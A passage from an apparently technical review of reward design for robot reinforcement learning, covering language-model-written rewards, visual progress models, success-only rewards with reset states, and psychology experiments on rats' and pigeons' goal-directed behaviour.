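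Field and colleagues listed every variable with its data type, which greatly reduced coding errors. They also let the language model set the sizes of the success bonus and the penalty for ending an episode early. Eureka had added a fixed bonus, which could be far too large or too small relative to the terms the model had written. With both changes, each of the five models produced a reward that led to more than five turns per episode, but none did without control over the bonus and penalty.

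Each search had five rounds of four candidate rewards, and each candidate got a short training run of 150 million simulation steps. The best reward then got a full run of 8 billion steps. The highest result was 5.48 turns per episode, compared with 4.92 for a reward that experts had tuned. The generated reward used 7 variables and 24 lines of code, while the experts' used 66 variables and 111 lines. Episodes with the generated reward lasted 24.1 of a possible 30 seconds, compared with 27.2 for the experts' reward, so the faster hand also tended to fail sooner.

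These policies relied on information that only the simulator has, such as the object's exact position. Field and colleagues therefore trained a second policy to copy the first one's actions using only touch and joint readings. On a real robot hand, it turned objects faster and more stably than a policy trained the same way with the experts' reward.

### Adding video to the loop

Eureka's statistics cannot distinguish a robot that pushes a package to its target from one that throws it there. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, added video to the loop, which runs as follows:

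1. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks, such as walking to a package, placing both hands on it and pushing it.
2. It writes four or eight candidate rewards, each with terms for the subtasks and a large bonus for success.
3. The software trains a policy on each candidate and records three episodes.
4. GPT-5 receives images from each episode along with the value of every reward term. It gives each subtask a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains why.
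5. The software keeps the candidate with the highest average mark.
6. GPT-5 rewords a subtask if its description left room for the wrong behaviour, then writes new candidates based on the best one.

After five rounds, the software returns the best reward it has found. In one round, a simulated humanoid moved the package by leaning its torso against it. GPT-5 gave the hand-contact subtask 0.5 and reworded it to require continuous contact with both hands. It then multiplied the reward for moving the package by the contact score of the weaker hand. If one hand scores 0.8 and the other 0.1, the humanoid gets a tenth of the reward for moving the package.

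In another task, an arm held a charger just in front of a socket without pushing it in, because the reward barely rose over the last part of the approach. The revised reward included a term that rose steeply within the final centimetre.

Lee and colleagues tested the system in simulation on 12 tabletop tasks and 4 whole-body humanoid tasks. They measured success with the benchmarks' own checks. To judge whether a policy had followed the instruction, they had GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, rate five videos of each policy from 1 (an unrelated or failed attempt) to 5 (everything done as intended). GPT-4.1 rated each video four times, and each task had three training runs, so a task's score is the average of 60 ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

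| Reward | Tabletop: success | Tabletop: instruction score | Whole-body: success | Whole-body: instruction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Eureka, also with GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Hand-written dense reward | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Success only | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that Eureka, which receives only success rates and reward statistics, often completes tasks in ways that depart from the instruction. In the clearest example, the package task, Eureka's policies got the package to its target in 95 per cent of episodes, but their instruction score was only 0.29 because they threw it. The Reward Design Agent's policies always succeeded and had an instruction score of 0.67.

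However, the results for individual tasks show a large gap of this kind in only one other case out of 16, lifting a peg upright, where Eureka had a success rate of 100 per cent but scored 0.46 for following the instruction. On eight of the 12 tabletop tasks, Eureka's policies nearly always succeeded and scored at least 0.88 for following the instruction. "Frequently" therefore seems too strong, though the problem may be more common in long tasks, where there are more ways to reach the same end state.

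The judge's scores may also be unreliable. To reduce bias, Lee and colleagues used a different model as judge from the one that wrote the rewards, but they report no comparison with human judges. In the basketball task, the Reward Design Agent's policies never scored a basket, yet the judge, GPT-4.1, gave them a perfect 1.00. Lee and colleagues note that the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from trying to throw it. Without this task, the Reward Design Agent averages 0.60 on the instruction score for the whole-body tasks and Eureka averages 0.46, so the Reward Design Agent still leads, but by less.

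Most of the gain comes from the video analysis. On the package and charger tasks, adding it to Eureka's loop raised the average instruction score from 0.35 to 0.82, and adding subtasks raised the score only to 0.84. The Reward Design Agent also did best on the one tabletop task that requires a tool, pulling a cube with it in 84 per cent of attempts, compared with 75 for Eureka and 64 for the hand-written reward. But it succeeded only 67 per cent of the time at both stacking cubes and inserting a peg, where Eureka reached 99 or 100. Each task had three training runs, so a single failed run could explain the 67 per cent.

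### Scoring progress from camera images

The code that these systems write needs exact positions and contacts, which are available in a simulator but usually not on a real workbench. Researchers have therefore trained models to estimate progress from images. A common method uses time as the label, so an image 60 per cent of the way through a successful video gets a score of 0.6. In a new attempt, that score means the scene looks like that point in a successful one, not that the robot has a 60 per cent chance of success.

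Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, began with 30 successful videos of each task. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, divided them into stages such as reaching, grasping and moving. One network then learned to recognise the current stage from recent images, and another learned to estimate progress within it. With K stages numbered from 0, a robot in stage k with progress p earns

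k/K + p/K

at each step, or 1 once it has succeeded. If the hammer task has four stages, an arm halfway through the third earns 2/4 + 0.5/4 = 0.625.

Yang, Chen and colleagues trained policies from scratch on 14 simulated tasks. On all of them, their reward did better than VIP and LIV, two older visual rewards that compare the current image with a picture of the goal. It matched or beat the hand-written reward on several difficult tasks, including one in which the arm pushes an object with a stick. In three tasks that demand more precision, policies trained with the new reward pulled a cube successfully in 96 per cent of episodes, pushed one in 94 per cent and picked one up in 63 per cent. Policies trained with the hand-written reward did about the same at pulling and pushing, but picked up the cube in 96 per cent of episodes. The researchers tested the reward on a real robot only by scoring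 recorded videos, without training a policy.

*DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that receives an instruction, the current image and two earlier ones. It outputs a status, such as success or collision, and a progress score from 0 to 1. Fang and colleagues use the progress score to supplement the true success reward. In simulation, the model scores the scene after every five actions, and they multiply each score by 5 divided by the maximum number of steps. The scaled scores in an episode therefore add up to at most 1, the same as the reward for success.

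The model was also tested on a real arm controlled by π0, a vision-language-action model. This kind of robot policy is built on a model trained on images and text, and it turns camera images and an instruction into movements. After 10 to 20 practice episodes, adding the progress score raised success from 6 trials in 10 to 8 for stacking cups, and from 4 in 10 to 7 for putting a ball in a basket. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

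*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needs only one successful demonstration of each task. It first trains a network on ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles to judge whether two five-frame clips show the same part of an action. The non-matching clips come from elsewhere in the same video, from other videos, or from the same part played backwards. During robot training, the network compares the robot's last five frames with every part of the demonstration, and the position of the best match is the robot's estimated progress. The robot earns 1 point whenever that estimate reaches a new high and nothing otherwise, much like the reward for record distances in *SimToolReal*.

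RARM did best overall on nine simulated tasks, but training also included a reward for success, and some episodes began partway through a demonstration. The real-robot tests again started with π0. The table below shows successes out of 30 trials, before training and after 90 practice episodes with each reward. RoboMeter is a larger vision-language model that also scores progress.

| Task | Before training | Success only | RoboMeter | RARM |
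|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Picking up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Folding a shirt | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

RARM helped most with folding, because the robot almost never completed all three folding stages by chance. But on the passing task, RoboMeter's dense reward led to fewer successes than the sparse reward, so using a poor estimate of progress can work less well than using no estimate.

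### Learning from the robot's own successes

Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, use no demonstration videos or progress labels in their main method. They sort the robot's own past episodes into successes and failures, and train a network to tell which group a given state and action came from. If f is its estimate that they came from a success, the reward is

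r = r_success + λ × log[f / (1 − f)],

where λ sets the weight of the shaping term, and a cap keeps the logarithm within a fixed range. An f of 0.8 means that the state and action were four times as common in successes as in failures, and gives a logarithm of about 1.4. An f of 0.5 gives 0, and an f of 0.2 gives about −1.4. The network keeps learning from new episodes as the policy improves.

Policies trained first by imitation and then with this reward reached final success rates above 80 per cent on 16 simulated kitchen tasks. They also learned faster than policies trained with the success reward alone or with the other shaping methods compared, including an off-the-shelf vision-language model that scored progress. On a real arm, the method's success rate exceeded 80 per cent on each of three tasks. With the success reward alone, the arm failed to improve on two of them, picking up a toy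 corn cob and opening a drawer.

### How well the defences work

Learners can also exploit these scores, as the simulated hand did when it hovered between the camera and the object. The four projects protect against this differently.

Fang and colleagues added simulated failures to the training data. Earlier models were often trained instead on successful videos that had been cut short, which contain no dropped objects or missed grasps. Fang and colleagues caused collisions by switching off the motion planner's collision avoidance, missed grasps by moving the grasp target so that the gripper closed on air, and drops by adding random rotations while the robot carried an object. In each case the progress label rises until the failure and then falls. Automatic checks discard episodes in which the intended failure didn't happen, for example when the gripper caught the object anyway.

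Including the failures reduced the model's average error from 0.131 to 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers did not test whether this improvement leads to better policies. On videos of real robots, the error was much higher, at 0.259. The failures are all accidents of a few known kinds, so a learner may find a misleading arrangement that resembles none of them, such as holding the hammer so that it hides the nail.

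Yang, Chen and colleagues try to detect unfamiliar images instead. One network learns to compress and reconstruct familiar scenes. If it reconstructs the current images badly, the software resets the estimated stage to the first. A second detector measures how far the image's features are from those in the successful videos. As this distance grows, the software relies less on the progress network and more on the closest match in the videos. Beyond a set limit, it gives no credit for progress within the stage.

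The researchers never removed these detectors to test what they contribute. They did remove a separate check that stops the stage from advancing until another network recognises a firm grasp. Without it, policies often moved to the target with an empty gripper or dropped the object on the way. The detectors may withhold reward from a sensible new way of holding the hammer because it looks unfamiliar, or accept a failed grasp that closely resembles a successful one.

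RARM withholds its reward when it cannot find a good match. The threshold differs for each part of the demonstration because almost any clip scores highly against some movements. The software sets the thresholds by comparing the demonstration with itself, taking the best score each clip receives, and subtracting 0.5. If the robot's clip scores below the threshold, its progress stays where it was.

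In one pair of attempts at folding a shirt, the failed attempt earned half as much reward as the successful one with the check on, and about 1.9 times as much with it off. This is only one pair, but removing the check also slowed learning on the two simulated tasks where the researchers tried it. Making the check too strict slowed learning as well.

Yang, Wang and colleagues warn that small changes in contact or force may not be visible, and that repeated movements are hard to place within a demonstration. Hammering has both problems. The fifth blow looks much like the first, so the software may match it to the wrong part of the demonstration with high confidence.

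All four methods also use the true success signal during at least some of their training, but its effect depends on its size. In the stage-based reward, an arm near the end of the last stage can earn almost 1 per step, nearly as much as for success. If success ends the episode, the arm may earn more by waiting, like the robot that hovered beside the bin. The real-robot version of *DenseReward* avoids this by subtracting 1 point for each block of actions until the task is complete and adding the progress score, which is at most 1, so waiting can never earn a positive reward.

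Tsao and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises their combined reward also maximises success under certain conditions, including a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. The proof relies on an action that once led to success being able to do so again, so it does not cover a hammer that slips in the gripper on one swing and stays put on the next. It also assumes exact counts of how often each state and action occurred, whereas the experiments used a neural network to estimate the ratio.

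The method also protects against tricks that raise the policy's score but end in failure. It adds those episodes to the failures, so the score for that behaviour should fall. Failures made a clear difference in one simulated task, where learning slowed as the researchers replaced more of those in the comparison group with successes. Like HEPO, the method still depends on a correct success signal.

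### Choosing a method

Rewards written by a language model suit tasks that the designer can simulate accurately. The method needs a simulator that reports positions and contacts, a reliable success check and enough computing power to train many policies. The Reward Design Agent trains 20 policies for a tabletop task, which takes 20 to 40 hours on one GPU. For a humanoid task, it trains 40 policies, which takes 240 to 360 hours. A person can read the reward code, add up the reward for a few possible episodes and correct the code before training continues.

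Visual models are more useful on a real robot, where exact positions are hard to measure. The stage-based method needs a few dozen successful videos of each task and works best when the stages always come in the same order. RARM needs one representative video. *DenseReward* can score a new task from its instruction alone, but its training used more than 26,000 episodes and its errors are larger on real images. Success visitation matching needs either a success detector or a person to label each episode. To start, it also needs either a policy that occasionally succeeds or some demonstrations.

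Hand-written terms still make sense for a single task with a few clear stages and good sensors, as the cube-picking results suggest. They are also better for limits on speed and force, which a camera cannot measure well. For the hammer arm, a designer could use a visual model to guide the reach and grasp, then switch to measuring the nail's height directly once hammering starts.

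## Rewarding only success

A designer can also leave out the shaping terms and reward only the finished task. An untrained hammer arm would earn that reward about once in 100 million attempts, so the designer needs another way to make success more common. Researchers have mostly done this by helping the learner gain more from failed attempts or by starting episodes closer to the end of the task.

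### Treating a failure as a success somewhere else

Suppose an arm has to push a box 20 centimetres to the left and instead pushes it 10 centimetres to the right. Under a sparse reward, this attempt earns the same reward as not moving at all. But the push would have succeeded if the target had been where the box stopped. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) turned this observation into a training method.

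The policy receives the target position as an input, so one network can handle many targets. It loses 1 point at every step until the object is close enough to the target. After each episode, the software stores every step with its original target, then again with a substitute target, such as the place where the object ended up. It recalculates the reward for the second copy as if the arm had been aiming there. The same actions would have moved the object the same way whatever the target was, so the altered record is still accurate. The method needs an algorithm that can learn from actions chosen for a different target.

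Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested relabelling failures on a task with a row of switches. Each action flips one switch, and the learner has to match a target pattern. With 40 switches there are about a trillion patterns, so a learner that flips switches at random will practically never succeed. A standard algorithm solved the task with up to 13 switches, and the same algorithm with relabelled failures solved it with up to 50.

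They then trained a simulated arm to push a box, to hit a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, and to lift a box to a point in the air. The algorithm solved all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. The best substitute targets were places the object reached later in the same episode. On a real arm, the lifting policy succeeded in 2 trials out of 5, and in all 5 after retraining with small random errors in the box's position.

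The method failed on all three tasks when the researchers replaced the binary reward with one based on the object's distance from the target. They suggest two reasons. First, a distance reward can differ a lot from the success condition. Their best version subtracted the squared distance in metres at each step, so the penalty is 0.0064 for a box 8 centimetres from the target and 0.0036 for a box 6 centimetres away. The difference is tiny, although only the closer box meets the 7-centimetre limit for success. Second, the distance reward penalises a push in the wrong direction, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all.

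This is evidence against simple distance rewards, but not against shaping in general. Most designers add shaping terms to the reward for success, whereas Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced that reward with the distance. They acknowledge that the rewards that worked for difficult tasks, such as the one Popov and colleagues wrote for stacking bricks, were usually more complicated than theirs.

Relabelling also teaches little when the object never moves, because the substitute target is just where the object already was. Random movements hardly ever lift a box, so nearly all the substitute targets in the lifting task would have been on the table, while the real ones were in the air. Andrychowicz and colleagues could not train this task until they started half the episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found that mixing in some targets on the table also worked. *Overcoming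 Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (Nair, McGrew and colleagues, 2017), which Andrychowicz co-wrote, left out the episodes that began with the box in the gripper, and relabelling alone always failed at lifting.

The hammer arm would have the same difficulty. If it drove the nail 3 millimetres, the software could count that as a success for a 3-millimetre target. But an arm that never hits the nail would learn nothing about hammering from this method.

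### Starting episodes near the end

Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, made the starting states the main source of help. Their system, OmniReset, needs to know which object to move, where it should end up and where the robot can work. It then generates four kinds of reset state in a simulator:

- the object lies on the table and the gripper is somewhere else;
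- the gripper is next to the object, either open or closed;
- the gripper holds the object in the air;
- the object is at or near its goal, with the gripper close to it.

The software produces the states near the goal by placing the object in its final position and knocking it loose with small random forces. Every training episode starts from a randomly chosen stored state.

Suppose the hammer arm began a quarter of its episodes at each of its four stages, and random movement again had a 1 in 100 chance of completing each stage. Episodes that began with the hammer above the nail would succeed 1 time in 100, so about 1 in 400 of all episodes would end with a driven nail. Once the arm could drive the nail from there, getting the hammer above the nail would have a known value, and episodes that began with the hammer in the gripper would start to produce useful corrections. Yin and colleagues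 saw learning spread backwards like this, from states near the goal to the whole table. The order resembles backward chaining in animal training, except that nobody has to decide when to move to the next step.

The reward in *OmniReset* (2026) includes shaping terms, although Yin and colleagues describe the method on their project page as having "no reward shaping". At each step, the learner receives up to 0.1 for having the gripper near the object, up to 0.1 for having the object near its goal, and 1 for success. In the paper, the researchers make the narrower claim that the same terms and weights worked for every task. Moderate changes to the weights made little difference, and they attribute the results mainly to the variety of starting states.

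### AlphaNIST: twenty assembly tasks and one reward

In *AlphaNIST* (October 2026), Zhang, Akinola and colleagues removed the dense terms as well. They trained a simulated arm on a standard test board for robotic assembly from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The board has 20 tasks, including pushing pegs into holes, meshing gears, plugging in connectors and threading nuts onto bolts. Some parts are only 4 millimetres across.

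The arm earns 1 point when the part is within 1 millimetre of its fully assembled position, which ends the episode. At every step it also loses points according to the size of its action and the speed and torque of its joints. This penalty discourages violent movement but does not measure progress. Episodes also end after 15 seconds, or when a joint exceeds the real robot's speed or torque limit. The policy receives the part, the place where it belongs and the robot as point clouds, with no label for which of the 20 tasks it is doing.

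As in OmniReset, the episodes start from a stored collection of states, ranging from a loose part to one that is almost in place. The software does not pick among them evenly. If a share p of the recent episodes from a given state succeeded, the software picks that state with a probability proportional to

ε + √[p(1 − p)],

where ε is a small constant that gives every state some chance. The square root is 0.5 for a state the policy solves half the time, 0.3 at 90 per cent, about 0.1 at 99 per cent, and 0 for a state it always or never solves. The learner therefore spends most of its practice on starts where the result is still uncertain. This method, called *success-guided sampling*, comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers.

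Zhang and colleagues compared one policy trained on all 20 tasks with 20 policies trained on one task each. They also repeated both kinds of training with two dense terms added to the reward, one for having the gripper near the part and one for turning the part the right way. The table shows success rates in training.

| Policy | Binary reward | Binary reward plus dense terms |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for all 20 tasks | 98.2% | 17.8% |
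| A separate policy for each task | 81.4% | 78.3% |

Training the shared policy with the binary reward took 410 GPU-hours, compared with about 16,100 in total for the 20 separate policies.

These rates cover every kind of starting state, including parts that were almost in place, so 98.2 per cent is not the success rate for parts lying loose on the table.

The separate policies' average also hides large differences between tasks. With the binary reward, they almost never succeeded with the smallest nut, the 4-millimetre peg or one of the rods, mainly because small parts are hard to pick up. If their success rate on those three tasks was close to zero overall, they averaged about 96 per cent on the other 17. Most of the shared policy's advantage would then come from the three tasks, for which the learner may have needed practice at grasping larger parts.

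The dense terms seem to have helped with the same small parts. The separate policies trained with these terms had their lowest success rate, 45.0 per cent, on the smallest nut. So a learner with only one task and a part that is hard to pick up may still need shaping, although practice on related tasks made it unnecessary here.

### Why the shared policy did badly with dense terms

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the dense terms favour different partial solutions for parts of different shapes, whereas the binary reward uses the same criterion in every task. They did not test this explanation, but the 8-millimetre peg may be an example. With the binary reward, the shared policy learned to let go of a peg it was holding in the middle and pick it up again near one end, which leaves enough of the peg free to go into the hole. A term that rewards keeping the gripper close to the centre of the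 part discourages this change of grip.

Another possibility is that the dense terms made finishing the task less rewarding than continuing. This is an inference from the published numbers, not something Zhang and colleagues found. Success is rewarded once and ends the episode, while the dense terms add reward at every step, as they did for the hammer arm that collected more reward by waiting beside its tool.

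In OmniReset, both dense terms run from 0 to 1 before weighting. If the same is true in AlphaNIST, where each has a weight of 0.01, they can pay up to 0.02 per step. The arm takes 25 actions a second, so a full episode has 375 steps. Without discounting, an arm that kept a correctly turned part just outside its hole could collect up to 375 × 0.02 = 7.5 points, compared with 1 for finishing. With a discount of 0.99 it could collect

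0.02 × (1 − 0.99³⁷⁵) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 1.95.

At a discount of 0.99, waiting could earn more than finishing whenever more than about 69 steps, or 2.8 seconds, remained. With a discount below about 0.98, finishing would always earn more. Neither paper gives the discount it used, so it is unclear whether waiting could have earned more in either. The gripper will also rarely earn the maximum reward. At half the maximum, and with the same 0.99 discount, waiting out the whole episode is worth 0.98, slightly less than success, and the control cost reduces this further.

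Even if waiting did earn more reward, it could not fully explain the shared policy's 17.8 per cent success rate, because the separate policies had the same dense reward and averaged 78.3 per cent. The shared policy also improved with more practice. With about 256,000 simulated robots in parallel instead of 64,000, it reached 77.4 per cent with the dense reward, in a separate evaluation where the binary reward led to 97.4 per cent. If waiting earned more reward, extra practice should have made it more common. The incentive to wait may have slowed learning or lowered the final success rate, but something else must account for the difference between shared and separate training.

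A designer could check whether the arm held parts near their holes until time ran out in the failed episodes. Retraining with 10 points for success, or with the same terms in potential-based form, would also help separate the two explanations.

Zhang and colleagues tested only one pair of dense terms, and only at weights of 0.01. They say that these weights match those in OmniReset, but the OmniReset paper gives 0.1. Its formula also gives the 1 point for success at every step while the object stays in place. If the episode continues, a robot that has finished receives up to 1.2 per step, compared with at most 0.2 for one that waits. With that reward, Yin and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of three assembly tasks, and the policies succeeded in about 90 to 95 per cent of simulated attempts. Dense terms can therefore work well alongside varied starting states, at least when each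 policy has one task. The result in AlphaNIST is good evidence against adding these particular terms to the reward for a shared policy, but it does not show that dense rewards in general are worse.

### Guidance in the starting states

The binary reward doesn't specify how to assemble anything, but the learner still gets a lot of help from the states it starts in. Starting with the part already in the gripper spares it the search for a first grasp, and starting with the nut partly threaded lets it practise the last turn before it can do any of the others. *AlphaNIST* notes on its project page that these states are not demonstrations, because nothing shows the arm how to get from one state to another, though they do indicate which situations are worth reaching.

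All four conditions used the stored states, so the experiment does not show what the binary reward would achieve without them. The researchers did test the sampling rule, and in the largest runs with the binary reward, picking the states evenly reduced success from 97.4 to 84.3 per cent. The amount of practice mattered more, since the same method reached only 38.6 per cent with about 1,000 simulated robots.

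Designers also still have to do some work for each new task. Under UW Lab's *Create a New Task*, the instructions for adding a task to OmniReset, they enter the object's final position and a tolerance for success. The tolerance is 2.5 millimetres in one example and 5 millimetres for looser tasks such as stacking cubes, and they may need to adjust it. For the hammer arm, the designer would need a simulator that can place a nail at any depth in the wood and reproduce the wood's grip on it. On a real bench, someone would have to set up each half-finished job by hand.

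### Methods that nobody specified

Zhang and colleagues also trained separate policies to assemble several parts in one episode, in any order, and rewarded them only when every part was in place. Success fell from 99 per cent with one part to 92 with five and 84 with ten. A policy that placed each part correctly 98.3 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would also complete all ten about 84 per cent of the time. Having to choose an order therefore seems to have reduced success only slightly.

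In one episode, the arm fetched a USB connector from a distant corner, put it down nearby, assembled a rod and came back to insert the connector. In another, it threaded a nut with small turns because a neighbouring connector left no room for large ones. With single parts, it rolled a nut from its edge onto its flat face, and it turned another nut along its bolt by tapping one side. No reward term described any of these actions, and a term for a firm grip at every stage would have discouraged several of them.

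Some methods that work in simulation will fail on a real robot. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tried theirs on one, but Yin and colleagues have. Some of Yin and colleagues' simulated policies turned a peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it, which needs precise timing and often fails on real hardware. They therefore trained several policies, added random errors to the actions, and kept the policy that performed best despite the errors.

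They then trained a camera-based policy to copy the chosen one, and tested it on a real arm. It inserted the peg in 35 of 41 attempts, screwed in a table leg in 31 of 55 and fitted a drawer in 8 of 52. In simulation, it had fitted the drawer 84 per cent of the time. In the real attempts, the robot could drop the part and try again until a person had to step in. Only 22 per cent of the peg attempts succeeded on the first try.

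### When pushing replaces grasping

A learner can also get its first successes by imitation. *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026; first released September 2025) started with a vision-language-action model that had already learned from demonstrations, then trained it further in simulation with a reward of 1 for each successful episode and 0 for each failure.

In the first version, *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025), the robot makes eight attempts from each starting scene. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two attempts succeed, each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so the actions in the successful attempts become more likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the rewards are identical and the software discards the group. As with success-guided sampling, the learner learns most from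 scenes it sometimes solves.

The extra training raised average success on 12 two-armed tasks from 38.3 to 68.8 per cent. In one task, where the robot must pick up a hammer and hit a block, success rose from 28.1 to 87.5 per cent. But the method failed completely when the starting model never succeeded, and it barely improved models that succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. The demonstrations served the same purpose as the stored starting states in AlphaNIST.

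In another task, the robot had to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, it grasped the can, carried it over and put it down. After the additional training, it pushed the can across the table instead. The same thing happened in a task of placing one object beside another. Li and colleagues call this "pushcut", short for "push-driven shortcut", and present it as the discovery of a more efficient method. They explain that grasping and pushing earn the same reward, so the reward did not favor the method the robot had been shown.

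Whether the push is a fault depends on what the designer wanted. RLinf's *RL with RoboTwin Benchmark* lists the instruction for this task as "move a can to beside the pot", and a push does that. Another task's instruction is to pick up a shoe and place it on a mat, so shoving the shoe onto the mat would not follow it. Pushing might also be unacceptable for reasons the instruction leaves out, for example if the can were open and full or the table scratched easily. On a rougher table than the simulated one, a pushed can might tip over.

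*PolicyTrim* (2026), which describes a method for making such robots faster, points out that the same binary reward also does not distinguish a short success from a long one. The robot also learns less from this reward as it improves. At a success rate of 99 per cent, about 92 per cent of groups of eight attempts contain no failures, so the robot learns nothing from them. *PolicyTrim* adds a reward for saving steps. A discount or a control cost, as in AlphaNIST, also favours shorter episodes.

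If the method matters, the designer can make the success check stricter and keep the reward sparse. Andrychowicz and colleagues did this in 2017 by putting the targets for their lifting task at least 10 centimetres above the table, so that the arm had to grasp the box. For the can, the check could require that the gripper lifted it off the table on the way. But a stricter check makes early successes rarer, so the designer may need more demonstrations or more starting states with the can already in the gripper.

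## Whether trained animals know what a tool is for

The rewards a rat or a crow earns in training cannot show whether it is pursuing a goal or repeating a routine, and the same is true of a robot. Psychologists therefore change something after training, such as the value of the reward or the choice of tools, and watch whether the animal adjusts its behaviour accordingly.

### Making the reward worthless

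A rat trained to press a lever for sugar pellets may press because it wants pellets and has learned that pressing brings them, or the sight of the lever may simply trigger pressing. Adams and Dickinson described a way to tell the difference in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981).

*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) summarises an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for pellets. The experimenters then let the rats eat pellets and injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several rounds of this, the rats ate fewer pellets than a comparison group that had received pellets and injections at separate times. Both groups then got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced anything. The rats that had learned to dislike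 the pellets pressed less.

No pellets arrived during this final test, so the rats could not learn from it that pressing led to something nasty. A rat had to combine two things it had learned separately: that pressing brings pellets, and that pellets are now bad. The comparison group makes it unlikely that the injections had just made the rats sluggish.

In Robert Rescorla's more specific version, which Balleine and colleagues also describe, rats could press a lever or pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for sugar solution. After illness had put them off one of the rewards, the rats cut back on the action that used to earn it, so they must have learned which action brought which reward. This knowledge is still limited, because a rat can know that a lever brings pellets without knowing anything about how the lever works.

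The length of training can change the result. Adams reported in 1982 that lever pressing fell after devaluation if the rats had trained for a moderate time, but not if they had trained for much longer. The overtrained rats seem to have been pressing out of habit. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites a long series of replications of Adams's finding.

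Repetition does not always produce a habit. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had pressed for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less if they had drunk some just before the test. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failures to induce habits in people. How a trial begins can matter as much as the number of trials. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats quickly became insensitive to devaluation when every trial started with the lever sliding into the cage. Results can also differ between behaviors in the same animal. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity*, mice with long training kept pressing the lever after devaluation, although their licking and visits to the food tray still depended on the reward's value.

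An animal may even fail the test because it has not yet learned that the reward is worthless. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. Half the rats received an illness-inducing injection immediately after their one session with sugar. The other half received it six hours later, too late to link the illness to the sugar. In an unrewarded test the next day, the rats injected immediately did less of the second action than the others but just as much of the first.

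In a second experiment, all the rats had the injection immediately, and half of them tasted the sugar again before the test. These rats did less of the first action too. Balleine and colleagues argue that a rat has to taste the sugar again to learn that it is now unpleasant, and that actions further from the reward depend on this experience. Picking up a tool is usually the action furthest from the reward. An animal that still picks up its tool after devaluation may therefore have a habit, or may not know that the food is now unpleasant.

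### Changing the effect of the action, or the tool

Another test breaks the link between the action and its result. The experimenter delivers food whether or not the animal presses the lever, or only when it doesn't press. An animal guided by the effects of its actions should stop pressing. But it can discover the change only by experiencing it, so the experimenter has to distinguish a prompt adjustment from slow retraining.

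An animal could pass both this test and the devaluation test without knowing how its tool works. A closer test of that knowledge is a choice between a working tool and a useless one, after the animal has earned the same rewards with both. If it picks the working tool, its reward history cannot be the reason. Testers can also offer new materials, such as rubber and polystyrene blocks after training with stones. A preference for the blocks that work can't come from past rewards for those blocks, though it may come from their resemblance to the stones.

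### Pigeons that pushed a box under a banana

In 1917 Wolfgang Köhler described hanging a banana out of reach of six chimpanzees. A wooden crate stood about 2.5 metres from the spot below the banana. All six jumped for the fruit and failed. One paced for several minutes, then suddenly moved the crate to within half a metre of that spot, climbed on it and leapt up to grab the banana. Köhler attributed such sudden, complete solutions to insight rather than trial and error.

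Shupe (2024) points out in *The irreconcilability of insight* that researchers usually recognise human insight by asking people whether they had an "aha" experience. Animals cannot answer, so the case for insight in animals has to rest on their behaviour. A further problem with Köhler's chimpanzees was that little was known about what they had done with boxes before.

In *'Insight' in the pigeon*, Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984) gave Köhler's problem to pigeons. Pigeons do not normally push objects to a target or climb on them to reach something, so the experimenters could control all the relevant experience. They taught each bird to push a small cardboard box towards a green spot, which they kept moving around the base of the chamber wall. They did not reward pushing when the spot was missing, and the birds stopped doing it. They separately trained the birds to climb onto a fixed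 box and peck a toy banana hanging above it. They also left each bird alone with the banana out of reach until the bird stopped jumping and flying at it.

For the test, they hung the banana 41 centimetres above the floor and put the box somewhere else. There was no green spot, and no bird had ever earned food for pushing a box with the banana present. Three birds behaved in much the same way. Each stretched towards the banana and looked back and forth between it and the box, then rather suddenly began to push the box towards the banana, checking and correcting its direction on the way. Each bird stopped pushing in the right place, climbed onto the box and pecked the banana. This took one to two minutes. A fourth bird took 24 minutes, but it spent the first 20 under 1,000 watts of lighting for the film camera, and solved the problem within four minutes after the experimenters turned the lights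 down.

Seven other pigeons had different training:

- Two had learned to peck the banana but not to climb. Even with the box directly under the banana, they stretched for a few minutes and gave up. One stumbled onto the box and fell off.
- Two had learned to climb and peck but not to push, and they never pushed the box.
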